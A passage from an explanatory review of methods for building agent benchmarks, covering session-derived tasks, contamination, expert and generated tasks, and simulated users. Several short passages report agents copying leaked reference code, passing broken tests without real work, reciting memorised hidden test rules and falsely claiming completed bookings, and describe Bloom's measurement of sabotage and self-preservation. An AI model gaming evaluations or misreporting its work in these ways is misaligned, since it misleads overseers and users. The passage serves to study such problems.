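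One task involved a list of internet addresses allowed to use a service. An empty list should let everyone in, but a list of only address ranges should block addresses outside those ranges. A mutant let everyone in when the list had ranges but no individual addresses. The first version of the tests tried only lists with both ranges and individual addresses, so the mutant passed. The second version added the missing case. Across all tasks, the first usable versions of the tests missed 271 of 1,307 mutants.

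Mutants can't reveal tests that are too strict, because a test that rejects everything except the reference solution also rejects every mutant. SessionFarmer therefore gives the task to a *blind solver*, an agent that sees the statement and the starting code but not the answer. The agent that wrote the tests reads the solver's work and decides whether it meets the requirements. If the tests give a different verdict, the test-writing agent revises them and reruns the earlier checks. Each finished task took an average of 1.8 hours of machine time, including time spent on rejected cases.

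### What refining the tests gained and lost

Lu and colleagues compared the first and final tests on 30 tasks where this process had changed them. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, judged whether each of 87 solutions by GPT-5.6-terra was correct. It accepted 50 and rejected 37. The tests made these mistakes:

| Mistake | First tests | Refined tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct solution | 34 of 50 (68%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
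| Accepted a wrong solution | 3 of 37 (8%) | 9 of 37 (24%) |

The first tests often required details of the original code that the task never mentioned, and rejected almost any other approach, right or wrong. Loosening the tests made them accept 17 more correct solutions and 6 more wrong ones. For GPT-5.5's solutions, false rejections similarly fell from 81% to 49%, while false acceptances rose from 12.5% to 30%.

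The refined tests are better at showing whether an agent has improved. As with a model judge, this depends on the gap between the share of correct solutions the tests accept and the share of wrong solutions they accept. The gap grew from 24 to 42 points, so a real gain of 10 points would appear as only about 4 points on the refined tests, compared with about 2 on the original ones.

Refinement reduces the total number of mistakes only if enough solutions are correct, and here more than half were. At the same error rates, the refined tests would produce more mistakes than the first ones if fewer than about a third of solutions were correct. If only one in ten were correct, about three quarters of the refined tests' passes would be false. A team with very hard tasks should read the passing solutions before relying on the results, and a team that uses a test to block unsafe releases may prefer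 the first tests, which are stricter.

These figures cover only tasks whose tests changed, and a model supplied the labels. They also combine the effects of the mutants and the blind solver. Nine of the 30 first versions failed the basic checks on the starting and finished code, so some of the improvement may have come from fixing plain errors.

Lu and colleagues built a second set of 56 tasks from a company's private code, and four engineers who had written that code reviewed 28 of them, with two reviewers per task. The engineers accepted the boundaries of the episode in 95% of reviews and the choice of sessions in 96%. They accepted the task statement in all 52 reviews that reached it. This is good evidence that a model can recover what a programmer was trying to do. But the engineers didn't review the 242 public tasks, and they didn't review the tests, which are known to have a high error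 rate.

### Four ways to handle a changing request

Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RealClawBench*, used 76,155 sessions in which employees of one organization worked with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that edits files and runs commands. Their benchmark and the three above treat the user's request differently:

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | How it grades the result | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
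| REAP | One original message, unchanged | Existing tests that failed before the original change | 132 |
| RealClawBench | A complete instruction, rewritten from the session | Scripts that check the final files and output | 281 |
| SWE-Together | The first request, then feedback from a simulated user | A model judge with a fixed list of goals | 109 |
| SessionFarmer | One statement that combines all the sessions | New tests and a model judge of code quality | 242 |

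REAP preserves the developer's wording, but only for conversations with a single user message that led to an accepted change. It grades agents with existing tests. In an early version, some of these tests had failed because of faults in Meta's build system, so an agent could later pass them without changing any code. Jha and colleagues now use a model to discard unrelated tests. They then run each remaining test three times on the starting code and keep it only if the last run fails.

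SWE-Together keeps the back-and-forth between user and agent. After each turn, a simulated user gives feedback from the original session if the new agent's work calls for it, and otherwise stays silent, so an agent that has already handled a point never receives the complaint about it. Wu and colleagues count how many corrections each agent needs, counting each hint as a fifth of a correction. Claude Opus 4.8 needed 1.4 per task and MiniMax-2.7 needed 2.2. When four people had to choose which of two conversations involved the real user, they picked the simulated one 46% of the time, close to chance.

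The simulated user can still respond poorly when an agent takes an approach that the original user never saw. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) addresses this by generating new replies from the user's goals and conditions instead of replaying the recorded messages in order. A generated reply fits the situation better, but we can be less sure that the user would have said it.

Three of these benchmarks remove most of the material a team would need to test whether agents ask clarifying questions. REAP drops ambiguous requests, while RealClawBench and SessionFarmer fill in the missing details. SessionFarmer would also reject the timeout session because it requires at least 100 lines of changed code. SWE-Together keeps incomplete first requests but acknowledges that it covers ambiguous, open-ended work poorly. Lu and colleagues suggest a good alternative, which is to give the agent only the opening message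 and have a simulated user answer its questions from the later messages.

### How selection distorts the score

Each of these projects discards most of the sessions it starts with. SWE-Together kept 109 of 11,260 sessions, or about 1%. Many of the filters are sensible, since nobody can replay a session that depended on a live service or a deleted project. But the sessions that remain can differ from ordinary use in ways that change the score.

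For example, agents solved 37% of the SessionFarmer tasks whose original session contained no objection from the user, and 26% of those with at least one. Much of this gap may come from session length. After Lu and colleagues adjusted for the number of user messages, the gap shrank to about 2 points, with an uncertainty of more than 13 points either way. Still, the same agents would have scored lower on a suite drawn only from sessions with objections.

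Keeping only accepted work tends to raise scores. SWE-chat has no record of a session if the user discarded all of the agent's work, because Entire saves conversations together with commits. A model gave the recorded sessions an average success rating of 73 out of 100. The share of missing sessions is unknown, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that the average would be 66 if 10% of all sessions were missing and deserved a zero, and 51 if 30% were.

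Relying on accepted code also leaves out whole kinds of work. Requests to explain code are common in SWE-chat, but SessionFarmer and REAP can only grade code changes, so they can't turn a session that ended with an explanation into a task. RealClawBench keeps some of this work, and 31% of its tasks are questions about data or code.

Sampling messages at random can overrepresent long sessions. Suppose 90 sessions have 2 messages each and 10 have 42 each. The 10 long sessions contain 70% of the messages, so they will supply most of the sample. A team should sample sessions instead. A few busy projects can also dominate a sample. Two of the 61 projects in SessionFarmer's public set supply 77 of the 242 tasks, and the larger of the two is Entire's own code.

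### A sampling scheme with weights

A team can correct for uneven sampling if it knows how many sessions each group contained. It takes all sessions from a fixed period, removes automated ones, and puts each session into exactly one group. It then draws sessions at random within each group, taking more than a proportional share from rare but important groups. If group $h$ has $N_h$ of the $N$ sessions and the agent passes a share $\bar{y}_h$ of the tasks from that group, the estimated pass rate for all sessions is

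$$\hat{S}=\sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\bar{y}_h.$$

Lv and colleagues define the same kind of score for RealClawBench, with task categories as the groups, though their main ranking uses the unweighted pass rate.

Suppose the programmers had 10,000 sessions last month and built 150 tasks from them:

| How the session ended | Sessions | Tasks | New agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer kept the code | 6,200 | 40 | 36 (90%) |
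| Agent answered a question | 2,300 | 30 | 24 (80%) |
| Programmer gave up | 1,400 | 30 | 12 (40%) |
| Programmer filed a complaint | 100 | 50 | 10 (20%) |

The agent passed 82 of the 150 tasks, or 55%. But complaints make up a third of the tasks and only 1% of the sessions. The weighted score is

$$0.62(0.90)+0.23(0.80)+0.14(0.40)+0.01(0.20)=0.80.$$

The same agent would therefore score 20% on complaints alone, 90% on accepted work alone, 55% without weights and 80% with them. Each task from the first group stands for 155 sessions, and each complaint stands for 2.

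The weighted score has a margin of error of about 7 points. A simple random sample of 150 sessions would reduce that to about 6 points, but would probably contain only one or two complaints. Oversampling complaints gives the team enough of them to study, and the weights keep the extra complaints from lowering the overall score. The team should still report each group separately, since complaints barely affect the overall 80%.

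Weights can't make up for a group with no tasks. If the team couldn't replay any session in which the programmer gave up, it wouldn't know how the agent performs on 14% of its use, and the true pass rate could be anywhere from 74%, if the agent failed all of those sessions, to 88%, if it passed them all. The same problem arises within a group when only the simplest sessions are easy to rebuild. It therefore helps to draw the sample first, then try to rebuild each session and write down why any attempt failed.

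RealClawBench follows the first part of this advice. Lv and colleagues choose candidates before the final quality filters and guarantee a minimum number from rare categories. They compare the finished benchmark with the original sessions on task type, number of user messages, available tools and tool calls. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the differences were all below 0.05. This suggests that the benchmark preserves the mix of work, but it doesn't show whether the tasks that passed the filters were easier than the rest, or whether rewriting made them clearer.

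### Consent and personal data

Traces can contain names, passwords, private messages and company secrets, often from people who never used the agent. The user's permission doesn't cover a colleague whose email the user pasted in.

The projects obtained permission in different ways. The developers in SWE-chat chose to install the logging tool and published their sessions in public projects. RealClawBench uses only employees' sessions, and Lv and colleagues report that the organization authorized the collection and research in advance. That approval came from the employer, and an employee may find it hard to refuse. For SessionFarmer's private tasks, the data's owners gave permission, and Lu and colleagues used only model services that the organization had approved for internal data. This restriction matters because a team that sends its traces to an outside model for labelling has shared them,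 even if it never publishes a task.

Before releasing SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues ran one program to find personal details such as names and phone numbers in prompts and replies, and another to remove passwords and access keys. SWE-chat doesn't collect images. Lu and colleagues removed further identifiers before publishing their tasks. For RealClawBench, people reviewed every task after automatic screening, and a later audit of all 281 tasks found no remaining personal or confidential data. Customer traces need at least as much care. Tool results are a particular risk because one database query can return the records of people unrelated to the request.

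Removing personal data can also remove what makes a task difficult. Suppose an airline passenger's booking is under "Jon Smyth" but the passenger writes "John Smith". If a program replaces both names with "[NAME]", the agent no longer has to notice the mismatch. The team could instead invent two names with the same kind of mismatch and use them consistently in the conversation and the database. Lv and colleagues similarly replace private services and files with stand-ins that behave the same way, and they drop a case if they can't make it safe without changing its meaning. Dropping such cases is right for a public benchmark, but it adds another selection effect, because tasks that involve private services are more likely to be left out.

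Screenshots are also lost. One SWE-chat user sent a screenshot to report that a supposedly fixed feature was still broken, but the public record has only the text, so an agent that replays the conversation has less information than the original agent had.

Making a request clearer changes it, even when it contains nothing private. RealClawBench turns requests that refer to earlier conversation into complete instructions, and 92% of its tasks state an explicit constraint, such as a file path or format. Lv and colleagues treat these constraints as signs of real user intent, but they counted them after the rewriting, which may have added some. If someone rewrote the timeout request to name the payment timeout, the task would no longer test whether the agent asks which timeout the user means. A team that can't publish its traces can keep the original wording under restricted access, as Meta does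 with the REAP tasks. It can then run the agent on both versions to see how much the rewriting changed the result.

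## Adapting benchmarks, commissioning experts and generating tasks with models

A new agent has no recorded sessions to draw tasks from, privacy law may stop a hospital from reusing its patients' conversations, and most benchmarks built from recorded coding sessions leave out unclear requests. A team with one of these problems can adapt tasks from published benchmarks, pay experts to write them, or have a language model generate them.

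### Adapting a published task

LangChain tests Deep Agents on selected coding tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a published benchmark. It runs them through Harbor, a framework that converts many agent benchmarks to one format. Each task comes with an instruction, a working environment, tests and a reference solution, so the team has much less to build.

Suppose the programmers in the earlier example want to test whether their coding agent runs the project's tests before it reports success. They could adapt a Terminal-Bench task in five steps:

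1. Read the tasks and shortlist those where the behaviour matters. The project needs tests that the agent can run, and a plausible first repair should fail at least one of them.
2. Run the original task in the new setup with a model that has a published result, to check that the move hasn't changed the task.
3. Rewrite the request in the style of the team's own users, and change details such as file names and required values so that a memorized solution fails.
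4. Extend the pass condition. The original tests check only the repaired program, so the new grader also looks in the trace for a test run after the last edit.
5. Update the reference solution, then rerun it along with the do-nothing script and the shortcut.

Tasks from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, are smaller. The model receives a request and a list of functions, and the grader compares its function call with the expected one. An airline's developers could choose a task with two similar functions, replace those functions with their own tools for changing and cancelling a booking, and write a new expected call. If their tools accept dates in two formats, the grader has to accept both.

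Sometimes existing tasks can be reused with only new grading. For TAE-Bench, a benchmark of agents' efficiency, *Beyond Task Success* (2026) took 85 tasks from open-source benchmarks and added the material needed to grade the agent's process. The benchmark also has 106 newly written tasks. The borrowed tasks include 33 of the 43 that require an agent to infer something unstated, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours in a spreadsheet. Borrowing can therefore provide difficult problems with little effort.

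Choosing tasks by their low pass rates is risky because broken tasks also have low pass rates. To build Harbor-Index, a set of 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks, the Harbor team started with 6,627 candidates from 54 benchmarks and kept the 1,311 that leading models solved in at most 6 of 18 trials. A model then inspected the tests and traces and rejected all but 307. Human reviewers still found that about a third of the hardest remaining candidates were broken. In GAIA2, for example, a simulation never sent the events that the agent was supposed to react to, so every run timed out.

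Those first runs cost more than $300,000 in computing, though a full run of the finished set costs a few hundred dollars. A team that needs 20 tasks for one behaviour can avoid most of this expense, but someone still has to read the tests. The Harbor team found that FeatureBench had left the reference code where the agent could find it, and stronger models copied it.

The agent's tools also determine which tasks are suitable. The Harbor team compared a text-only harness with others that let the model see images. When only one of the two harnesses solved a task that required reading a picture, it was the one with image access 12 times and the text-only one once. If a team's own agent can't view images, such tasks will be of little use for measuring any other behaviour.

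### Contamination

*Contamination* means that test material, such as questions or solutions, has entered a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory instead of skill. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting results on a benchmark it had published.

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the solution and tests, and in the strongest cases a judge checked that it hadn't given away too much. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this in one case when given only the task's ID. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model had memorized.

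Flawed tests increase the advantage of models that have memorized the original fix. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name does not appear in the task description. A model that has memorized the fix can reproduce the name, while one that solves the problem independently will probably choose another and fail.

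GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning included an unstated parameter memorized from the software's later release notes. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Memorization could therefore produce a gain of that size, though these results don't show that it caused the rise.

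OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Solving every sound task would give a score of only about 70%, but the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so at least 10 points of that score must come from broken tasks. Some of those passes may come from memorized solutions or lucky guesses, and others from tests that accept incomplete fixes.

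More recent models show stronger signs of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested whether agents know rules that appear only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0. One task asks for a Bach-style harmony but doesn't specify the range of each voice. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. While solving tasks normally, it stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3.

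A model judge identified these rules, and a capable model could infer some of them, such as vocal ranges, which are in music textbooks. An earlier audit by Schaeffer and Räuker provides stronger evidence. They edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, and Kimi K3.1 kept following the original rule.

Changing familiar tasks can also indicate whether a model has memorized them. MaxxBench alters the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. In the November study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the originals to 62.5% on the altered versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Memorization could explain these drops, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Testing a model trained before DeepSWE appeared would help separate the two explanations, because that model can't have memorized the originals.

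The clearest evidence concerns *base models*, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. After answering one question from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out others from the same test. It reproduced 96% of the problems with their reference solutions, and in one case copied a typo. Counting every leaked item as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. This scoring is deliberately harsh, since the model might have solved some leaked problems without having seen them.

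When a team compares two prompts on one model, contamination affects both versions but can still hide a difference, because a model that has memorized the answer may pass with either prompt. Comparisons between models are more vulnerable, since one model may have been trained on the test and the other not. The team can run both the original and altered tasks, base decisions on the altered ones, and keep those private. For tasks published online, OpenAI recommends password protection and *canary strings*, unique markers that let developers find test files and exclude them from training data.

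### Commissioning experts

OpenAI concluded from its second audit that experienced developers should write benchmarks specifically to test models. Bug reports and tests from public projects were written for people working together, often after long discussions that the task leaves out. Expert review can't fully make up for this. To create SWE-bench Verified, three engineers checked each of 1,699 problems, and 500 were kept, or about ten reviews per kept task. The later audit still found flaws in about 82 of the 500.

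Domain experts privately write the tasks for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Snorkel AI, which sells expert-made data, grades with code instead. Snorkel accepts a task only if it matches current professional practice, takes an expert meaningful time, and has a result a program can check. For example, it would expect a structural engineer to build a 3D model in Rhino or SolidWorks, not AutoCAD.

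Grading with code is cheaper than paying reviewers each time the agent changes, but requiring it excludes tasks where quality depends on judgement. For example, when two rebookings both follow the airline's rules, a human travel agent can often tell which one a family would prefer. A team could check the rules with code and pay reviewers to grade a small set of such cases.

Snorkel's experts submit a description, input files, a list of tools, the expected result and grading criteria. Engineers then build the task and try to break it. An airline could also have a second expert attempt the task without seeing the answer, to catch missing details before any agent runs.

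*Position* (2026), a paper on predicting AI's effects on jobs, argues that domain experts should lead the construction of benchmarks and define realistic completion, acceptable quality and meaningful failure. Machine learning researchers would contribute versioned tasks and reproducible scoring. The paper cites the original SWE-bench as a success, which it attributes to engineers recognizing the tasks as genuine. OpenAI's audits show that genuine tasks aren't enough, since a real bug can come with a test that rejects a correct fix.

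Experts can also make results more useful by labelling what each task requires. *OfficePrism* (2026) reports separate results for seven business functions and finds differences that the overall score hides. It also traces the cause of each failure. If airline staff labelled every task with the policy it tests, a developer could see that an agent handles refunds well but often misapplies the rules for missed connections.

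Once expert tasks are published, others may train models on them, sometimes openly. PRBench contains 1,100 expert-written tasks in finance and law. *RAR^2* (2026) uses half of them to train models and the other half to test them. This is a legitimate experiment, but any later test of those models on all of PRBench will include tasks used to train them. Because expert tasks are expensive, they are best used for specialized or high-stakes behaviours, with some kept private.

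### Generating variations from a seed case

A language model can turn one good task, called a *seed*, into many. The team names the dimensions that should vary and gives the model one combination at a time. For the timeout task, these might be:

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What the request leaves out | Which setting, which file, or the unit of time |
| Where the answer is | Only the user knows, a project note, or the change history |
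| Cost of a wrong guess | Live payments fail, or a test script runs slowly |
| How the user writes | One short line, or a long message with irrelevant details |

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. The agent should ask a question in the 12 where only the user knows the answer and look up the answer in the other 24, so the set also tests for needless questions. A person should remove combinations that make no sense before the model writes anything. Listing the combinations first prevents the model from repeating the kind of vague request it tends to write most often.

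The instructions to the model matter too. *Screen2Bench* (2026) has a model build tasks from screen recordings of office work. Each task's request should sound like it came from a supervisor, and it must not reveal the answer or name the buttons to press. The correct result must also follow from facts the agent can find on the screen, which helps prevent impossible tasks.

A text-similarity check can then remove near-copies, but it will miss tasks that differ in wording and test the same decision, such as "Raise the timeout" for payments or search and "Increase the limit" for uploads or downloads. Someone should compare the tasks within each combination and keep only those that test something the others don't.

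HiL-Bench's two automated checks can find impossible tasks and giveaways here too. If a strong agent repeatedly fails even when the request includes the missing fact, a person should check the task for errors. If the agent reliably passes with no way to ask for that fact, which only the user should know, the project probably gives it away or makes it easy to guess.

Automatic checks still miss many faults. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a system that builds coding tasks from finished code changes. Three engineers from the same organization reviewed a random 30 of about 600 tasks and rated 15 good, 9 acceptable and 6 poor. Only one engineer rated each task, so the exact proportions are uncertain. The grader was wrong in 5 of its 58 verdicts, each time rejecting a solution because the task description omitted details of the original change. Comparing models' pass rates can't reveal such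 a fault if it lowers every model's score equally.

Variations on one seed also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because an agent that fails one will often fail the others. Suppose there are $n$ tasks in all, with $m$ from each seed, and $\rho$ is the correlation between results for tasks that share a seed. The set is then about as informative as this many independent tasks:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

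If results on variations of the same seed have a correlation of 0.5, 200 tasks split evenly among 10 seeds give only about as much information as 19 independent tasks, compared with about 133 if they are split among 100 seeds. Generation therefore works best when a team already has a varied collection of real or expert-written cases and wants to fill specific gaps.

A team can also use results to guide the next round of tasks. *EvoProbe* (2026) runs agents repeatedly, analyses their failures and revises the benchmark accordingly. This concentrates effort on weaknesses, but tasks aimed at one agent's weaknesses would disadvantage that agent in a comparison with one that wasn't used to create them.

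### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic has released two open-source tools that create test scenarios automatically. Petri tests a model in varied conversations with simulated users and tools, then summarizes the model's behaviour, which can help researchers discover unexpected problems. Bloom takes a researcher's description of one behaviour and measures how often and how severely that behaviour occurs. Anthropic built the tools partly because evaluations take a long time to write and may then leak into training data or become too easy.

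Bloom analyses the description of the behaviour, generates scenarios that might provoke it, runs the model being tested in them, and has a model judge score the transcripts. The first release covered 16 models and four behaviours, which Storyboard18's *Anthropic launches Bloom to study real-world AI behaviour* lists as delusional sycophancy, instructed long-horizon sabotage, self-preservation and self-preferential bias.

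*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) reports that its judge's scores correlate strongly with the researchers' hand-assigned labels. This means that the judge and the researchers rank transcripts similarly, but not that they agree on how often the behaviour occurs. If a judge scored every transcript two points too high, its scores would correlate perfectly with human scores, but it would still report too many cases. The result applies only to Bloom, not Petri, and a team that describes a new behaviour needs to label some transcripts of its own.

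Gupta and colleagues also checked that Bloom could distinguish ordinary models from models they had deliberately made to misbehave. Any team can copy this test. The programmers, for example, could instruct one version of their agent never to ask questions, then confirm that it scores much lower on the generated tasks. If it doesn't, the scenarios or the judge needs work. Even if it does, the scenarios may not resemble real use, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes them as tests.

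### Simulated users

Some generated tasks also need someone for the agent to talk to. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, call a test interactive only if the agent's actions affect what the agent encounters next and this matters to the evaluation. A dialogue whose user messages are all fixed in advance doesn't qualify, however long it is. They also warn against turning every evaluation into an expensive simulation. The timeout test needs only one stored answer, but a customer rebooking a family has to respond to whatever the agent offers.

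τ-bench tells its simulated customer to reveal information gradually and not to make things up. As *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out, this customer ends the conversation only once the goal has been met, whereas a real one might hang up. τ²-bench gives the simulated user tools as well, so a telecom agent may have to guide a customer through a repair on the customer's own phone. Others now build on a third version, τ³-bench. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) adapts some of its tasks to test whether models can build agents.

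Two studies in 2026 replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with people. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited roughly 340 participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person completed four of 18 retail tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o. The researchers chose three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, ranging from tasks the agent never solved in five simulated runs to tasks it always solved.

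With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the 50% average that this choice of tasks produces with simulated users. The mismatch is larger when the tasks are split by difficulty. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in 60% of simulations.

Some of the difference on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. A task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about a third of the time, so a few of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. That selection effect doesn't readily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, but with only three tasks per level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

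Success rates also differed between groups of people. In the United States, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. A single simulated customer can't reveal such differences. The score also depends on which model simulates the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

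In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison with 451 people, 31 simulators and all 165 τ-bench tasks. An agent based on GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time. Simulated customers were more polite and provided more detail than people did. 29% of human messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. However, the participants were paid to play customers, and people with real money at stake might be even less patient.

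They also disagreed with τ-bench's grader, judging that 71% of the conversations it marked as failures were successful. Strict grading could explain part of this. But a customer may also believe an agent that claims to have made a booking when it hasn't, so human satisfaction can't replace checking the database.

Making simulators more human is difficult. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect their findings, some habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Ratings of how natural a simulated user sounds can also mislead. *VISTA* (2026), a simulation toolkit, had two graduate students rate messages for human-likeness, coherence and consistency with the user's goal, but a simulated user could score well on all three and still accept bad work.

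In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic measures would catch such faults. They altered simulators in ten ways, such as telling them to approve broken work or favour one agent. The measures from each of four earlier studies detected at most six of the ten alterations. Those adapted from VISTA almost always scored the simulators that approved broken work above the unaltered ones. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults.

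They also tested whether simulators rank agents in the right order, using 351 real sessions and nine agents. The best simulator put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as ratings based on real users' reactions. Their own simulator, based on Claude Sonnet 5, resembled real users more closely on their other measures but ordered only about 26 pairs correctly, so realistic conversation doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking.

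Researchers who still use simulation argue that recruiting people for every experiment is expensive and that human conversations are hard to repeat. Some also report encouraging results. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026), a robot agent completed 27 of 50 tasks with a human user and 29 with a simulated one, although the human's replies averaged 4 words and the simulator's 30. With only 50 tasks, the true completion rates could still differ by 15 percentage points.

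Others train simulators on user profiles. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) checks whether simulated users are realistic, stay consistent with their assigned role, and expose weaknesses in a customer service agent. Some of these checks reuse the criteria that rewarded the simulator during training, so high scores partly show that training worked as intended. People reviewed 500 samples per measure and agreed substantially with the automatic judge, but this agreement doesn't show that the criteria capture how customers behave.

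Zhou, Sun and colleagues would still use simulators for fast, broad comparisons. They suggest rerunning a smaller set of tasks with people in place of the simulator, covering each domain and including easy and hard cases, then reporting whether the ranking of agents and the main conclusions hold. An airline could use simulated customers to compare ten prompts, then test the best two with people before estimating how many customers the agent will satisfy.

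### Comparing the sources

Each source has a different main weakness, so many teams will need more than one. The ratings below are rough judgements and also cover tasks from real use, for comparison.

| Source | Realism | Control over what is tested | Cost | Contamination risk | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | High, but some sessions can't be rebuilt | Low | Medium to high, mainly for rebuilding environments | Low if private | Common failures and ordinary requests |
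| Adapted benchmarks | Varies by task | Medium | Low to medium, mainly for checking tests | High, but lower after changes | General skills and difficult problems |
| Experts | High if they follow current practice | High | High | Low until published | Specialized or high-stakes work |
| Model-generated variations | Depends on the seeds and checks | High | Low to write, more to check | Low if private and the seeds are too | Rare combinations and contrasting cases |
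| Simulated users | Medium, often too cooperative | High | Low per conversation | Depends on the underlying tasks | Comparing versions before testing with people |

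## Measuring how closely test tasks match real use

A task taken from a real session can still be unrealistic, because a team may change the request, the environment or the conversation when it turns the session into a test. Realism has several senses, and a task can match real use in one and not in another:

| Sense of realism | What to compare with real sessions | A mismatch in the timeout task |
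|---|---|---|
| Kind of request | Shares of bug fixes, questions, reviews and so on | The suite has only settings changes, but programmers mostly report bugs |
| Wording | The facts a request includes, and its style | The request names the file and line |
| Course of the conversation | Number and order of messages | The user never follows up |
| Environment | Files, tools, permissions and faults | The project contains one settings file and nothing else |
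| Recognizability | Whether a model can tell the test from real use | The project sits in a folder called `eval_task_17` |

A mismatch matters most if it would change a decision, such as which model to use or whether to keep a new prompt.

### What developers ask for

*Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) examined 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used a coding agent inside JetBrains' programming tools. About half the sessions had one user message, a third had at least three, and roughly one in ten had eight or more. A model sorted about 14,000 messages into 16 types, such as fixing a bug, planning a change or running a command.

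New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, but less than half of the messages in the JetBrains sessions with at least three messages. Users also asked the agent to explain the project's code, answer general programming questions, review changes and run programs, and often switched between these within a session.

The labels are approximate. When three models classified the same 100 sessions, any two of them agreed on about 76% of the messages, and there are no human labels to check the models' labels against. Errors on that scale could move an individual share by several percentage points but are unlikely to explain the gap between 94% and less than half.

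Slinko and colleagues then applied the same classifier to long sessions from three public collections. Running commands and planning dominated SWE-chat. DataClaw consisted largely of short operational requests, while SpecStory was closest to the JetBrains data but had more planning. The results also depend on the categories used. The SWE-chat paper, which used a different scheme and counted all sessions, found that explaining code was the most common specific request. The JetBrains researchers conclude that no single mix of tasks is realistic for everyone, so benchmark builders should state which users their benchmark represents and measure what those users do.

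### A score for the match

Slinko and colleagues call the pattern of requests in a set of sessions its *Task Flow*. It has three parts, which are the distributions of session lengths ($L$), task types ($T$) and transitions from one type to the next ($R$). For each part, they compare the real distribution $P$ with the benchmark's distribution $Q$ using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap:

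$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M=\frac{P+Q}{2}.$$

Subtracting each divergence from 1 gives three similarities, which combine into the TaskFlow Alignment Score:

$$\text{TFAS}=100\,(S_L\,S_T\,S_R)^{1/3}.$$

With similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.27 and its cube root is 0.646, so the score is about 65. An ordinary average would give 67. The difference grows when one similarity is very low, and a single zero makes the score zero.

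A benchmark can have a fairly high similarity score and still miss a large part of real use. Suppose half of all real requests are bug fixes and half are questions, and a benchmark has only bug fixes. The similarity in task types is still 0.69. A team should therefore look at the share of each task type as well as the score.

To raise the score, the researchers modified 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. They split each issue into three consecutive messages, then added questions about the project's code to 255 of the tasks. A search program chose how many questions to keep and where to put them so that the score would be as high as possible:

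| Version | Length | Task types | Transitions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue split into three messages | 0.491 | 0.740 | 0.582 | 59.6 |
| Split issue plus questions | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.688 | 77.8 |

The original tasks score 0 because each has one message and the target includes only sessions with at least three. The zero is a result of the choice of target, since about half of all JetBrains sessions also have only one message. Session length accounts for about two thirds of the rise from 59.6 to 77.8. Placing the questions at random would have given 77.1.

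The search program optimized the score directly, so the rise in the score shows that a team can bring an existing benchmark closer to a chosen pattern. It isn't independent evidence that the new tasks resemble real work. Several common requests, including planning and code review, are still missing because nobody has a reliable way to grade them automatically.

### Whether the closer match changed the results

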